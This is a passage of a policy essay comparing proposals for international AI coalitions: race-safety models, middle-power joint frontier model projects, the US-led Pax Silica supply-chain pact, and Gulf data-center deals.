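MacAskill, Aschenbrenner and Amodei all hope that a coalition would use its lead to be careful. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei argued that stopping AI development is impossible because authoritarian countries would continue if democracies stopped. But he argued that denying those countries chips for a few years would give democracies a buffer they could "spend" on building AI more carefully. Ordinary law could then restrain the race between companies inside the coalition.

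Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argued in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that this strategy is against American security interests whatever one's ethics or politics. He thinks researchers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so the country that wins the race won't control the result. He proposes that each government forbid its own companies to build AGI until they can show that it is controllable, and let them develop narrower tools in the meantime. He has since described part of the AI safety community as a camp that wants to "Race to superintelligence safely" because it believes superintelligence is coming anyway and its own side had better build it.

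They disagree largely about how long the safety work would take. If a coalition is eighteen months ahead and a safe system takes a year longer to build than a careless one, the lead is long enough. If the safe system takes five years longer, or nobody can tell when it is finished, the coalition must either let its rival overtake it or go ahead without finishing the safety work. It would also face that choice sooner than if it had not hurried to build up the lead.

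In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the chance of an AI disaster depends heavily on how developers train and test their systems, and on whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei announced in the same essay that Anthropic was delaying the training of its next model. According to Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle de nouveau à ralentir le développement de l'IA*, the delay is at least six weeks, and Amodei asked Congress to impose the same kind of slowdown on every competitor.

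So at least one leading developer has given up some time for safety. But six weeks is less than a tenth of an eighteen-month lead, and the request to Congress suggests that a company feels it can give up little on its own. A coalition would have the same problem with any strong project outside it.

China's response to a coalition meant to contain it also matters. In a September 2026 essay, Amodei predicted that export controls and related measures would significantly widen America's lead over three to five years, and accepted that slowing AI worldwide would require Chinese cooperation. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator quoted in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), called this contradictory.

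The United States might get better terms by bargaining from strength. But a government that expects to lose badly has good reason to hurry, steal or retaliate, and Amodei has not shown which response is more likely. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, adds that if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances, there is little reason to assume that the United States would still control it.

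### When fewer competitors make a race safer

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents a simple model of such races. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI, and that AI avoids disaster with probability s. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

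If everyone knows everyone's capability, a leader that is Δ ahead of the runner-up will choose

s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1.

To see why, suppose the runner-up overtakes the leader by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Overtaking is worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile only if es is greater than Δ, so the leader chooses the highest level of safety that doesn't give the runner-up a reason to overtake.

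This example is the strongest case for a coalition. Two American laboratories have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, a Chinese one has 0.6, and enmity is 0.5. The leader is 0.1 ahead, so it chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If the two American laboratories merge and keep the capability of the stronger one, the lead grows to 0.3 and the risk falls to 40%.

The benefit depends on which competitor the merger removes. If the Chinese laboratory is at 0.8 and the second American one is at 0.6, merging the Americans leaves the gap at 0.1 and the risk at 80%, unless working together makes them more capable. A merger can also have side effects that offset its benefit. In the favourable example, if bureaucracy cuts the merged laboratory's capability from 0.9 to 0.7, the risk returns to 80%. If the merger alarms China so much that enmity rises from 0.5 to 1, the risk rises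 to 70%, which undoes most of the reduction.

Extra competitors can make a race slightly safer when enmity is low. Suppose each team knows only its own capability, c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. With n teams and enmity e, each team chooses a level of caution s = c / (1 + e(n − 1)). At full enmity, adding a third team to a race between two raises the risk of disaster from about 67% to 75%. At an enmity of 0.1, it lowers the risk from about 39% to 37.5%, because the winner is likely to be more capable and can be more cautious. Friendly laboratories in allied countries may therefore gain little safety by merging, and most of the danger comes from a hostile project that is close behind.

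The model is highly simplified. In it, a team can achieve complete safety by going slowly enough, which Tegmark doubts, and a single project with no competitors would always do so. The model also leaves out what the winner does with its power afterwards.

### Too much power in one project

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) tentatively argued against merging the West's AGI development, mainly because doing so would concentrate power. With several separate projects, as in Bengio's network, the others could resist if one abused its position. A single project would end the race within the West but might intensify the one with China. The paper described the overall balance as very unclear.

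MacAskill's coalition is partly an attempt to get the benefits of a single project without giving one government control of it. Forethought illustrates this with a hypothetical 20% chance that the leader of a democracy would try to use AGI to rule as an autocrat. If four leaders had to agree before anyone could do this, and their intentions were independent, the chance would be 0.2⁴, or less than 1%.

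Democratic leaders' intentions aren't fully independent, because the same political movements and crises can affect several countries at once. A bigger problem is that the United States would hold 52% of the votes in MacAskill's plan, enough to make everyday decisions alone. For those decisions, only one leader has to go wrong, and the chance of that is still 20%. The protection comes from requiring allied consent for a few decisions, and from physical safeguards such as shared off switches and divided weights, if they work.

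In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei ranks democracies that are strong in AI second only to the Chinese Communist Party among the actors who might misuse the technology to seize power. Armies and police forces are harder to turn against the public because they need many people to obey, but a handful of people could direct an AI system or a drone force. He wants laws against domestic mass surveillance and propaganda, and more oversight from outside the executive branch.

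Current Affairs, a left-wing American magazine, considers his division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies far too simple, and objects to giving such a powerful technology to the American military. A coalition would answer this objection only if its other members could stop Washington from doing something it wanted to do.

The danger would be greatest if AGI advanced so quickly that the first project became, in effect, a world government. Forethought therefore recommends temporary terms, so that nobody has to design permanent arrangements in a hurry. MacAskill's draft treaty calls for permanent ones within five years of AGI, or in 2045 if that comes sooner. Intelsat's members got better terms when they renegotiated, but the American advantage was shrinking at the time. After AGI, the United States might be far stronger than when its partners joined, leaving them with much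 less to offer or withhold. Governments unwilling to take that risk could try to build a frontier model without the United States.

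## A frontier model built by countries other than the United States and China

Middle powers could pool their chips, researchers and money to train a frontier model of their own. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is feasible and that these countries' sovereignty depends on it. The memo has 29 authors, including Bengio, and most of them work at universities, research institutes and think tanks in Europe and Canada.

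This is a more modest goal than MacAskill's. His coalition would be far ahead of everyone outside it, whereas a group of middle powers would do well just to match American companies. But the group would have a frontier model that neither the United States nor China could take away. Power within the group would also be more evenly balanced than in any bloc that includes the United States, since no likely member owns most of the chips.

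### Dependent or weak

Abecassis and colleagues think middle powers face a choice between two kinds of vulnerability. A country that adopts American or Chinese models becomes dependent on them. The supplier's government could copy sensitive data, degrade or cut off the service, keep the best capabilities for itself, or demand worse terms of trade. The developers' choices about training data and behaviour also affect every application that runs on the model. Government services are the most exposed, because citizens can't opt out of services such as tax collection, whereas a company can change its AI supplier.

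A country that limits its use of foreign models avoids all this but may become weak relative to countries that use AI to raise productivity, make discoveries and strengthen their armed forces. If AI also speeds up AI research, the gap could widen quickly.

In 2026 the US government showed how easily a country can lose access to frontier AI. It used export controls to shut down Anthropic's Fable 5, then the leading frontier model, as Leicht (2026) recounts in *The Moonshot*. Washington acted for domestic cybersecurity reasons, not to put pressure on its allies, and by Leicht's account it hadn't seriously considered the effect on them. The risk is harder to manage because a country can't protect its access just by staying on good terms with its supplier.

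### Four ways to get frontier AI

Abecassis and colleagues compare four strategies by how close each gets to the frontier, how well it protects sovereignty and whether a country can afford it.

Importing closed models costs little at first. The buyer gets strong models, though they are several months behind the best. The models run on the provider's servers, so the provider can withdraw them.

Open models have published weights, so a country can run them on its own computers and no provider can cut off its access. Abecassis and colleagues reject relying on open models mainly because they lag behind closed ones, and they expect the lag to grow. They argue that national security agencies will press companies to stop publishing weights once models become dangerous enough. Licences can also rule out important uses, as Meta's licence for its Llama models does by prohibiting most military applications.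 The disadvantage of staying behind also grows over time, because the leaders' earnings fund their next models while the follower's whole economy works with inferior tools.

The licence objection seems the weakest of these, since a licence can't stop a copy that is already running. The size of the lag matters more. The memo puts it at over six months in the main comparison, but elsewhere at only three months for certain capabilities. A hospital could probably tolerate either lag, but an agency defending a power grid against cyberattacks might not.

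The third strategy is for each country to back a national champion, such as France's Mistral or Canada's Cohere. Abecassis and colleagues object that this duplicates expensive infrastructure and still leaves the champions behind. Champions may also need foreign owners or end up with them. *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Silo AI, a Finnish company supported by Finnish and EU supercomputers before the American chipmaker AMD bought it.

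Abecassis and colleagues rate the remaining option, a partnership, well on all three counts. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an article summarising the memo, makes their economic argument by comparing training a model to writing a book and running it to printing copies. Writing costs the same however many people read the book, so countries save a lot by doing it once together, and each can then pay for its own printing.

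However, this comparison unfairly favors the partnership, because it sets the first three strategies' results so far against what the partnership would achieve if it worked. If the partnership released its model a year late, it would be in much the same position as a national champion and would also have to consult more governments.

All four strategies also need advanced chips, which in practice means American ones, as Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge in a note. The partnership would therefore replace dependence on American models with dependence on American chips. This is still an improvement, because members could keep using the chips they already had if the supplier stopped selling, but they would still need the supplier for the next generation.

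### How the partnership would work

The partnership would concentrate its work at a few core sites, with fewer sites than member countries. Good researchers need to work near other good researchers, and chips in one place still have some advantage over the same chips spread across several. Other sites could contribute through federated learning, in which each computing centre trains on its own data and shares what the model has learned but not the data. France's national computing agency and the University of Bristol are already working on this, though at a far smaller scale than a frontier model would require.

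Members would contribute money, computers, data or staff and receive licences in return. All members might get the same rights, or larger contributors might get more. The agreement would also have to cover trade secrets, since frontier developers rely on them much more than on patents.

Responsible development is a goal in itself and also a way to recruit researchers. Abecassis and colleagues believe that many leading researchers dislike working for secretive, unaccountable companies and would join a transparent, democratically overseen project if it also offered good pay and enough chips. Governments would appoint and supervise the project's managers but let them run it, so that decisions stay fast.

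Finally, the partnership would bet on research ideas that don't depend on matching American spending, especially in reasoning and reliability. It would run many small experiments and a few large training projects. Abecassis and colleagues cite Mistral and the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which came close to the frontier for less money, as evidence that this can work. But they also say that neither company reached it.

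This bet is hard to combine with an open, transparent culture. As with MAGIC's research, a rival with more chips could gain more from a published discovery than the partnership would. The partnership would have to keep its best discoveries secret, which would make it more like the companies its researchers had wanted to leave.

Abecassis and colleagues don't name the founding members, set a budget or propose a voting rule. They also leave open how members would get the finished model. The founders could license it, run it centrally and give everyone access, publish it, or combine these approaches. For illustration, the memo assumes licensing.

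The decision about who holds the weights would determine whether the members really shared control. Publishing the weights would give the model to everyone, including the American companies. Running the model centrally would leave most members in the position of Estia and Velm, with accounts on servers in another country. Giving each member its own copy would protect members from one another, but the weights could leak from more places. Abecassis and colleagues argue that a group would find it harder than a single country to withhold a model, because its members would have different interests. That is plausible as long as no one country hosts all the servers.

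### An Airbus for AI

Tan and colleagues propose building on the companies and laboratories that countries already have. Each country would nominate at least one, such as the private firm Cohere or Japan's public laboratory RIKEN. These would jointly form a Public AI Company that handled the expensive first stage of training, shared computers and expertise, and sold one product under one brand. The national members would then adapt the model to local languages and run it in local data centers, much as national airlines fly the planes that Airbus makes.

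Tan and colleagues see this mainly as a coordination problem. They think the middle powers have enough talent and resources between them, but that their companies and laboratories compete for the same customers, grants and prestige. They also think public projects have paid too little attention to whether anyone wants the result. Sweden, Singapore and Spain have funded language models, but such models get little use. Even Mistral, which Tan and colleagues consider a technical success, had less than 4% of the French chatbot market in 2025.

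The Public AI Company would start by finding customers for existing open models. Ten people with 100,000 hours of chip time, which would cost about $150,000, could have a first product ready in three months. That is roughly 1/800 of the chip time in the earlier trillion-weight example, enough to adapt a model but far too little to train a frontier model. The company would begin with a few laboratories and plan to close down if it failed.

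The original Airbus started in the late 1960s, when European aircraft makers were too small and scattered to compete with Boeing and McDonnell Douglas. France and Germany formed a consortium, and the United Kingdom and Spain joined later. Governments helped pay for development and committed in advance to buying aircraft. France came to specialise in avionics and final assembly, Germany in fuselages, the United Kingdom in wings and Spain in tails.

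Airbus is good evidence that governments can create a successful competitor in an industry with enormous start-up costs and two dominant firms. Boeing's 747 cost the equivalent of $10–20 billion today to develop, so the cost of entry was comparable to that facing a new AI laboratory. But airlines keep their planes for decades, and an aircraft released a few years after its rival can still sell. AI companies release new models every few months, so a model that is a year late has to compete with much better ones.

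Demand was also easier to arrange for Airbus, which sold to a small number of airlines and armed forces, many with close ties to governments. AI has hundreds of millions of users, and Tan and colleagues accept that governments can't organise their demand in the same way. Governments could still buy the joint model for their own offices, which would give the company some income but wouldn't show that anyone else preferred its product.

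Other European consortia did worse. Tan and colleagues describe the cloud project Gaia-X as politically driven and commercially inefficient. Fluctuating funding and political support delayed the ITER fusion project, and budget disputes held back the Galileo navigation satellites. Airbus also failed with the A380, its largest airliner. To avoid similar trouble, Tan and colleagues want managers to decide on commercial grounds, without permanent national quotas for contributions. But governments that put in billions usually want jobs and factories in return, so this may be hard to maintain.

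### The moonshot

Leicht, who works at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, starts by assuming that the best models give their owners a decisive economic and military advantage, and that the United States can't be relied on to share them. If both assumptions hold, a country without a share in a frontier model is at the mercy of those that have one. Leicht has argued against these assumptions before and isn't certain of them now, but he thinks the evidence increasingly supports them.

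Leicht outlines a project that would cost about $500 billion over four years. More than half would go to chips and data centers, and governments would pay most of the total. The project would use the same methods as American laboratories because nothing else is known to work. Leicht considers research on entirely new approaches unlikely to succeed. If a better approach exists, he expects a laboratory with more chips to find it first.

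The core members would be the European Union, Canada and Australia. Leicht doubts that the United Kingdom, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, given their relations with the United States and their need for its security guarantees, but he would keep the invitation open. The United States could try to break up the coalition by offering one member new data centers or an exemption from export controls. To discourage members from leaving, the coalition would have them irrevocably commit most of their money, talent and infrastructure at the start. They would own shares in the resulting company but couldn't cash them in early. If the United States refused to sell the project chips, the members would threaten to withhold the equipment and materials that American chip companies need.

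The organisation would look like a private AI company, run by a small group of exceptional researchers. It would buy companies such as Mistral and Cohere for their staff and technology but wouldn't keep them separate, because Leicht thinks top researchers regard them as failures. Each government would appoint a senior "project czar" to handle the politics and keep officials from interfering with the technical work. Another $80 billion of the budget would go on maintaining public support through measures such as electricity subsidies and payments to regions that host data centers.

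If all this went well, Leicht thinks the project might release a frontier model within about two years. One difficulty is that AI agents already do much of the work at leading laboratories, and the project would at first have to rent its agents from the American companies it was trying to catch up with. Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for this kind of development.

Leicht doesn't expect governments to try any of this. He invites readers to treat the essay either as a plan or as proof that the idea is hopeless, and says that for now the best option is to negotiate access to American models.

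### What is a near miss worth?

The three proposals disagree most about the value of a model that falls short of the frontier. Abecassis and colleagues say the investment would still bring researchers home, produce useful data and improve public services. But they also say that only a frontier-competitive model would free members from the choice between dependence and weakness. By that standard, a lesser model would have benefits but wouldn't solve the problem that motivated the project.

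Tan and colleagues are willing to start well behind the frontier, provided that people use the product and the company can improve from there. Leicht thinks a "fast-follower", a company that stays a few months behind, makes little sense as a national strategy. If the United States withholds its best models, followers will find them harder to copy, and second-best models won't protect anyone. If it keeps selling them, importing models is cheaper than building them.

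This argument leaves out a third possibility, that American models might be available most of the time but become unavailable at short notice. The Fable 5 episode suggests this is realistic. A follower would then be valuable as an emergency supply, like stored gas in a country that normally imports it. It would also weaken American threats to cut off access. Leicht accepts that followers reduce this leverage a little, and would encourage them as part of ordinary economic policy.

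The right plan therefore depends on what a country expects from Washington. If it expects a permanent lockout, only a project on Leicht's scale is likely to help. The smaller company proposed by Tan and colleagues could be enough for occasional interruptions, and it would cost a tiny fraction as much. The Blueprint is the hardest to fit to either case, because it aims for the frontier without trying to match frontier spending, at least at first. It needs at least one research bet that succeeds and stays secret long enough to matter.

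### What governments had done by December 2026

Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, has made cooperation among middle powers central to his foreign policy. At Davos in January 2026, he called for "variable geometry", meaning different coalitions for different problems. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* reports that the aim on AI is for countries to avoid having to choose "between hegemons and hyperscalers" (the largest cloud computing companies).

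The most concrete result so far is access to supercomputers. On October 30, 2026, Canada became the 39th country to take part in EuroHPC, Europe's joint supercomputing organization, according to EuroHPC JU's *Canada Becomes the 39th Participating State of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking* (2026). Canadian researchers and businesses will be able to use JUPITER, a German supercomputer that is among the most powerful in the world. But researchers across Europe already rely on these machines, and Leicht's project would have to take them away from those researchers. Canada and the EU together still can't match the giant data centers in the United States, according to Loupia's *Pour peser davantage dans l'IA face aux États-Unis, l'Europe ouvre ses supercalculateurs* (2026).

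Other parts of the relationship are still promises. In their *Joint Statement* (2026), Canada and the European Union said they would work together on the technology behind AI, including computing infrastructure, data and models. They have yet to negotiate Canada's entry into the next Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, or settle what it would mean for Canada to become the EU's first associate member. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada and the European Union announce new Alliance for the Future* (2026) lists both as work for the coming months. Canada also has an AI alliance with Germany. Hogg's *Canada and Germany show what a middle-power AI bet looks like* (2026) reports that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, promoted the alliance at a conference in September.

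The day before the EU summit, the Canadian government promised to invest up to $1.6 billion in Cohere alongside Nvidia, the Canadian telecoms company Bell and Germany's Schwarz Group, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026). Cohere focuses on models for businesses and governments, according to Digital Journal's *Canada buying stake in AI firm Cohere to bolster tech sovereignty* (2026). The investment could make Canada less dependent on American suppliers, but it follows the national-champion strategy that Abecassis and colleagues reject.

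Canada's June strategy also included $2.3 billion for sovereign AI and a national supercomputer by 2031, as Stan (2026) reports in *Canada unveils $2.3bn AI strategy with papal nudge on safety*. For comparison, Meta plans to spend C$13 billion on a single data center in Alberta.

EFAI, the seven-country European laboratory with over €1 billion in initial funding, comes closer to a joint model. Its founders don't include Canada, Japan or South Korea, all of which Tan and colleagues want in their company. Its funding is thousands of times what Tan and colleagues wanted for their first product, but well under 1% of Leicht's $500 billion. By Leicht's reasoning, EFAI is likely to become another fast-follower. Tan and colleagues would judge it more by whether anyone outside the laboratory chose to use its models.

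## Pax Silica and the sharing of supply chains instead of models

The US government already leads a large AI coalition, Pax Silica, but its members don't build models together. The pact, which the State Department launched in December 2025, mainly coordinates how partner countries supply the minerals, chips, energy and data centers that AI needs. It also includes a very loose access agreement that helps partners buy American AI, while American companies still train and own the models.

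### What the United States wants from it

In Hudson Institute's interview *Pax Silica* (2026), Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who runs the initiative, says the United States has to win three races at once. It must make the best AI, sell it to most of the world, and secure the supplies needed for both. Partners help with the second race as customers and with the third as suppliers. He leaves the first to American companies.

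Helberg admits that the United States loses some of its edge when it exports technology, because more people then have that technology. He accepts this because he thinks the most widely used system wins, much as people prefer the app store with the most apps. "We want everyone on the American stack," he said, meaning every layer from chips to applications. He relies on security safeguards to keep the technology away from countries the United States distrusts.

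Helberg argues for a coalition because hardly any country has every capability. Singapore, for example, makes about a tenth of the world's semiconductors and runs better ports than the United States. He estimates that the group has roughly 76% of the world's chip manufacturing capacity, a figure that probably includes Taiwan, which participates but hasn't signed. Together these countries could expand production, limit how much they buy from any one risky source, and lower that limit over time. Private companies would run the projects. The United States takes part in all of them, which Helberg considers natural because most of the final customers, such as Nvidia and Apple, are American.

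In MacAskill's plan, allies would trade a secure supply of chips for a say in the joint project. Through Pax Silica, the United States is seeking the same supply without giving its partners any say over the models.

### What the signatories promise

The founding text, *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), is short, and most of its verbs are noncommittal. Australia's Department of Industry published it in full. In the clause that matters most to partners, the signatories say they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology. They don't define a trusted partner or specify how many chips a partner can buy or how soon it would get a new model.

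Frontier models appear once in the Pax Silica text, in a list of areas where the governments "encourage efforts to partner", alongside software, chips, minerals refining and energy. The text does not cover training a model jointly or sharing weights.

The clauses on security and trade are more demanding. Signatories intend to cooperate on screening foreign investment and on enforcing their own rules that protect sensitive technology and critical infrastructure. Helberg said he wants to avoid, for example, integrating supply chains with a country and then reading that a foreign military has bought its largest port. Signatories also intend to act together against dumping, which is selling goods so cheaply that foreign competitors go out of business.

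NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* reproduces a harsher version of the text, in which signatories seek to build "only" trusted networks, free from the control of "countries or entities of concern". Neither version names China, but the Australian one lacks both phrases, so a government that trades heavily with China would find it easier to sign.

Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, in *MDDI Statement on Singapore's Participation at the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), described the Declaration as "non-binding" two days after signing it. The Declaration has no budget, voting rule, or procedure for settling disputes. If the United States refused to supply a partner, or a partner sold a port to China, the other side would have no legal claim under it.

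### From seven signatories to twenty-five

The coalition has grown quickly, probably in part because signing costs so little.

| When | New signatories | Total |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States | 7 |
| January 2026 | Qatar, United Arab Emirates | 9 |
| February to June 2026 | Finland, India, Norway, Philippines, Sweden | 14 |
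| June 2026 summit | Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, European Union, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, Netherlands, Panama | 24 |
| By August 2026 | Italy | 25 |

Europe Sun's *US State Department to pilot AI supply chain platform in Panama* lists the 24 signatories after the summit. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, a timeline from a Washington think tank, gives the August total as 25. The Netherlands went months without signing despite repeated American requests, and its signature matters because ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, is Dutch. The European Union's signature was also in doubt, since Helberg had complained in January that Washington and Brussels were far apart on AI regulation. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) says the EU joined to secure chip supplies and create new opportunities for European business.

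Some countries have a looser connection to Pax Silica. Taiwan endorsed the Declaration's principles in a separate statement with the United States. Estonia became an observer, according to *Foreign Minister Tsahkna* (Estonian Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). Canada attended the first summit but wasn't among the 25.

On November 15, 2026, a smaller group of ten governments signed a further agreement, the San Francisco Declaration. Combs (2026) reports in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* that the signatories were the original seven plus Qatar, the UAE and India. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), they proposed five working groups, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs and the protection of technology. None of the five is for developing a model. The Netherlands,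 Germany and Taiwan, which have some of the strongest positions in the chip supply chain, did not sign.

### The AI Opportunity Statement

At the June summit, 35 countries also signed a separate statement on AI policy, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has published. The signatories support rules that encourage innovation and investment, and want a "pro-growth regulatory environment" in which companies can test and deploy AI. They also intend to widen access to computing power, invest in data centers and advance both open and closed models.

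MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes the declaration as a commitment to growth over strict regulation. That is a fair account of its tone, but it doesn't identify any rule that a government should repeal or avoid. Germany and Estonia both signed it while bound by the EU's AI Act, which Helberg had said would ensure that Europe never had an AI industry. American officials can quote the declaration when they object to a new rule, which may be its main effect so far. It contains no common safety standard of the kind Amodei wants.

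### Exports, purchases and industrial zones

The main channel for selling American AI abroad predates Pax Silica. In July 2025, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of complete AI packages, which combine chips, data center equipment, models and applications. A foreign government can then buy a working system from one group of companies instead of assembling its own.

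Pax Silica adds a "concierge" service to help signatories buy American AI products, according to *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. The think tank also found that non-American companies appeared to be ineligible to join the groups that sell packages of these products. A White House official had announced a scheme to integrate partners' own companies with American AI, but the Commerce Department's guidance a month later didn't mention it. The countries that signed the AI Opportunity Statement have since said they will "explore opportunities to jointly export our AI stack", which would require the US government to let their companies join the groups.

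The physical projects are at an early stage. One is a system, beginning in Panama, that would verify shipments of chips and minerals and speed trusted ones through customs. The State Department has offered up to $50 million for it. In March 2026, the department also said it intended to put $250 million of foreign aid into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, factories and chip supply chains, and hoped that private investors and sovereign wealth funds would add more. By mid-November, Bureaucracy Times couldn't confirm how much of the $250 million Congress had approved or the department had spent, or whether anyone had won the Panama contract.

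Industrial zones are the most visible and most contested part of the plan. In IANS's *AI security* (2026), Helberg listed an "economic security zone" in the Philippines among the initiative's tangible projects. The proposed hub would cover about 3,000 football fields. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of Filipinos were protesting against it as the ten governments signed in San Francisco. A hosting arrangement needs land and electricity, so local opposition can delay it even when both governments want it.

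### Two ways to divide up the world

The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule, published in January 2025, had instead sorted countries into three tiers of access to advanced chips. Companies in about eighteen close allies could buy the chips with few restrictions. Most other countries faced limits on how many they could import, and the rule effectively barred China, Russia and other adversaries from buying them.

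Middle-tier countries such as India, Singapore and the UAE, already important partners in other areas, resented the rule and objected that it would keep them at least a generation behind the frontier. The Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025, and all three countries have since signed the Pax Silica Declaration. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls the new approach a "volte-face" because it offers access instead of limiting it, and noted in March that it came with no licensing requirements.

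Under the diffusion rule, a partner such as India could look up how many chips its companies were allowed to buy, but under Pax Silica it has to ask the US government. The answer could depend on an unrelated dispute about tariffs, which Helberg says are probably the US government's biggest source of leverage. The published limits weren't dependable either, since the diffusion rule lasted only four months.

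### The case for it, and the objections

Pax Silica's great advantage is that it is feasible. Governments can start with projects between two or three countries and expand the ones that work, without having to agree on a laboratory's location, budget or voting rules. Members can also buy some of the best models in the world instead of spending billions on one that may arrive late.

*Pax Silica*, an analysis by the Spanish think tank Real Instituto Elcano, counts more than 50 points in chip production where one region has over 65% of the world market. A blockade, an earthquake or an export ban at one of these points could stop production everywhere else. According to Asia Times, the access clause benefits countries such as Japan and South Korea, which supply essential parts of the chain but worry about American protectionism.

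Elcano's main criticism is that Pax Silica creates a hierarchy in which "allies" belong to the supply chain and get priority in a crisis, while "clients" can buy chips and models only on Washington's terms. Elcano made this argument before India, the Netherlands and the EU had signed, when membership seemed to be for countries at the technological frontier. Costa Rica and El Salvador, which joined later, don't fit that description well. But the San Francisco Declaration has since created a smaller group within the membership. The founding text, however, has no clause giving even allies priority in a crisis.

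The Atlantic Council sees Pax Silica as a coalition based more on what each member can contribute than on shared values. At least three members have promised money from their sovereign wealth funds, and Qatar and the UAE are members because of their energy and capital. Countries that joined for economic benefits may leave if they are offered better terms elsewhere, so the Council argues that members must see value in the coalition beyond the next three years. It recommends that members let skilled workers move freely between them, agree on common standards, and pay for refineries in the countries that mine the minerals.

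Helberg replies that a "purity test" would leave the United States without friends, because many countries once did business with China that Washington now dislikes. He says he verifies what partners do and asks for strict safeguards where the technology is sensitive. A country that supplies only minerals can stay closer to China than one that makes advanced chips. He also describes the initiative as "a two-way street" in which members help set priorities. His answer on China is reasonable, since even the closest allies trade with it. But his reply doesn't answer the complaint about hierarchy, because members can shape the agenda and still have no assurance of access.

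*San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), an article in the official Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accuses the ten signatories of forming an "exclusive small circle" and blockading the AI supply chain. "Blockade" overstates the effect on most countries outside the group, which can still buy American chips and models.

### Can this bloc hold a lead together?

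Pax Silica does best at keeping outsiders behind. Its members control most of the machines and factories needed to make advanced chips, and they could make it harder for a rival to get them by enforcing their export rules together. But the United States doesn't always want to withhold chips. In the month it launched Pax Silica, it approved sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful but no longer leading chip, to selected Chinese customers. Elcano interprets this as a policy of keeping China six to eighteen months behind while using the revenue to develop the next generation. China also has leverage because it refines almost 90% of the world's rare earths, and Elcano expects some dependence on Chinese supplies to last at least a decade.

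Whether the members advance together depends on American companies. If these companies release each model everywhere on the same day, a hospital in Seoul and one in Chicago will improve at the same pace. Even then, South Korea's AI researchers won't necessarily keep up with America's, because Pax Silica gives them no right to the weights, the training methods or the models a company uses internally before release. By Shulman's reasoning, if AI does much of the research, those determine who builds the next model.

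The United States can also cut its partners off by refusing an export licence or, as with Fable 5, shutting down a model for reasons unrelated to them. Partners could retaliate by withholding lithography machines, memory chips or refined minerals, and the Declaration wouldn't legally prevent this. But Pax Silica exists partly to find second sources for such supplies, and each one it finds makes the existing supplier easier to replace. The partners have no comparable plan for replacing American models.

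## Data centers in the Gulf

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have some of the world's most ambitious deals to host data centers. Both governments have land, energy and tens of billions of dollars to invest, and want an industry that will outlast oil. They provide the sites and much of the money, while American companies supply the chips and most of the models. The UAE belongs to Pax Silica, but its access to chips depends on separate agreements with the US government.

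### Stargate UAE

During President Trump's visit in May 2025, the U.S. and UAE governments unveiled plans for a five-gigawatt data center campus in Abu Dhabi (U.S. Department of Commerce, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1*, 2025). A gigawatt is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. The Emirati AI company G42 leads the project. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, who controls G42, is also the UAE's national security adviser and the brother of its president, so it would be hard to separate the company from the state in a dispute.

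The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a one-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building for OpenAI with Oracle, Cisco, Nvidia and SoftBank, according to MEA Tech Watch's *G42 Secures US Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*. It will cost about $30 billion. The first 200 megawatts should start running in 2026, and IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi's 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026) described them as due on November 17.

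The US government cleared G42 to buy 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300-class systems in November 2025, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. The wider partnership allows up to 500,000 of Nvidia's latest chips a year. While the two governments were negotiating it, Reuters reported that G42 would get about a fifth of the chips and American companies operating in the UAE would get the rest. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said in January that the first deliveries would be enough for the initial 200 megawatts.

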